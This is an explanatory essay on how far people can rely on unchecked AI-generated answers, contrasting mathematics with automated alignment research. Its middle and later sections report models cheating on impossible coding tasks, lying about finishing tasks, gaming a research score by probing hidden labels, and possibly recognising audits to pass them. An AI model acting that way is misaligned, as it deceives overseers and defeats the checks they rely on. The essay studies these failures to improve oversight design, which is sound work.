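A random audit can justify relying on unchecked answers if occasional errors are tolerable. For example, a company that finds few errors in a random sample of AI-written summaries may reasonably use the rest.

Rare but very harmful errors are much harder to rule out this way. By the rule for clean audits, a company would need about 300,000 checks without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is harmful. If the company needs only 50,000 answers, checking all of them is less work.

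Using an answer can also reveal that it is wrong. A faulty program may crash, and a false lemma may lead to a contradiction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that science has corrected many bad judgements this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. This kind of correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

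Using an answer works as a check on it only if an error becomes visible, someone traces it to the answer, and the damage stays limited until then. Noticing and tracing an error can take years, as it did with Geoffrey Chang's inverted protein structure. The premise that people should not rely on unchecked answers is therefore strongest when an error would be hard to notice or impossible to reverse.

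### How mathematics is easier to oversee

Mathematics is a favourable case for oversight in four ways, and each advantage is weaker or absent in other work.

A proof assistant's kernel can check any proof that mathematicians can formalize, and its verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is. When a person or an AI model judges instead, a better generator can make the same judge less reliable, so developers need to retest the judge with each new generator.

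Delay in mathematics also does little harm. Number theorists have waited since 2012 for agreement on whether the abc conjecture has been proved, and meanwhile they can state it as an assumption in their work. A security team can't leave a report about a serious flaw unread for years, because an attacker may find the same flaw. Since doing nothing is also risky, the team can't decide what to do just by refusing to rely on unchecked answers. It can look for a step that is easy to reverse, such as switching off the affected feature while someone investigates.

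A wrong theorem seldom hurts anyone. The errors in OpenAI's October manuscripts mainly wasted some readers' time. When errors can injure people, as with drug doses in a hospital, someone has to check the work before it is used, and the worst possible error matters more than the average one. Mathematical errors can occasionally do harm too, because some encryption depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

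Errors in mathematical proofs are mostly not designed to fool the checker, which makes them easier to catch. Training a model against a checker already weakens this advantage. A system that deliberately hid its errors would be even harder to oversee. If it could recognise audits and behaved well only during them, it would pass every one. Auditors would have to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, and a clean record would be evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that they succeeded.

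### AI-written safety research

Research on whether an AI system is safe lacks all four advantages to some degree. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Some researchers hope to automate it by having each generation of AI agents study the safety of the next. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

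The assessment they have in mind is an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Developers can't test this directly by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of the model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these results show about the real system, and that judgement can't be checked mechanically the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof.

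Combining the results is just as difficult. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A safe model passes all five of a developer's tests, while an unsafe one has a 20% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all five about three times in 10,000, so a model that passes all five has about a 0.03% chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose that an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising that it is being tested and therefore passing every test. Each test alone can still miss an unsafe model 20% of the time, as before. But an unsafe model now passes all five about 10% of the time, so the chance that a model with five passes is unsafe is about 9%, nearly 300 times higher than before.

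Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that errors in AI-written research will be harder to spot than human ones:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents can make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
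- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their results agree more often than independent results would.
- A large body of research contains more hidden connections between results than people can trace.
- Some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

This argument is about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, but they cite developers' tests in which models misbehaved on difficult tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished a task in 29% of samples. The testers could see these failures, so the results show that models sometimes misreport their work, but not how often reviewers would miss a subtle research error.

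*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a more direct test. The researchers gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This resembles people supervising a system more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, and their work cost about $18,000.

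The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some changed their answer on a single example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others kept whichever random starting point scored best. Instead of learning from the weak teacher, agents on a programming task ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones.

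Tests on new data were therefore essential. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but a second worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the team tried another of the agents' leading ideas on a full-sized Anthropic model, the improvement was only half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' ideas in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. Checking therefore did not yet seriously limit this project, though they expect ideas to become harder to verify if agents optimize only for a score.

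Anthropic (2026) describes a second study, from August, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one alignment failure at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a model for about 30 minutes and measured the result on safety benchmarks. The company considers this work comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks measure whether a fix works, without relying on fallible human judgment.

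The benchmark makes it easier to tell whether a score has improved, but people still have to judge whether a better score on a test for deception means the model will deceive less in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Reading the method as well as the results gives some protection against a misleading score. *Automation collapse* distinguishes projects in which people only inspect how the trained systems behave from those in which they also read and analyse the algorithm. At a further level, people stop checking and trust the AI to know when it is right, which requires good evidence that the AI deserves that trust.

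Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to improve AI-written safety research. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the good habits carry over to harder tasks, though they would have to predict whether this happens because they couldn't measure it directly. Or they could use debate and similar methods to break hard judgements into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle evidence whose errors are correlated. In the five-test example, a critic could confirm every result without noticing that one weakness affects them all.

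### Lessons for designing oversight

A weaker version of the argument still holds after these objections. When a claim has no good certificate and an error would be harmful and hard to reverse, people can safely use only as many answers as they can check with methods they have reason to trust. Several design rules follow.

A developer should match how much AI work it relies on to how much it can check. It can still generate more, because extra candidates help if a reliable filter picks the best ones, and low-stakes work can go ahead with only an occasional audit. But a safety assessment that cites 2,000 AI-written experiments isn't automatically stronger than one that cites 20. If people can examine only 20 of the 2,000 and how their errors might be connected, the assessment should rest mainly on those 20.

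The generator should supply whatever makes its work easier to check. For mathematics this means a formal proof with a readable statement. Experimental work has no equivalent, but code, data and a full record of each run at least let someone repeat it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Saving these records during a run takes little computation, and reconstructing them later may be impossible.

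The final checker should be independent of the generator, but a critic used in training may need to learn alongside it. Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked poorly when the critic did not train with the generator. A critic that does can adapt when the generator finds new ways to mislead it. The developer therefore needs a separate check that neither of them has trained against, preferably with different methods and data. Wen and colleagues' new datasets served this purpose, and a person reading a random sample of the work can also serve it.

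Developers should also record how many attempts produced each result, since the best result from many attempts is weaker evidence than the same result from a single attempt. Limiting the number of attempts may not be enough. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed their agents' tricks only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

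Finally, someone has to judge whether the claim that passed the check is the one that matters. Kallel and El Louadi recommend making this a named job, with credit and paid time, because otherwise everyone may assume that someone else has done it. For a theorem, the person compares the formal statement with the original question. For safety research, the person decides whether a benchmark measures the behaviour that worries developers, and what result would change their mind. They should write that down before the agents start work, when nobody has a good score to defend.
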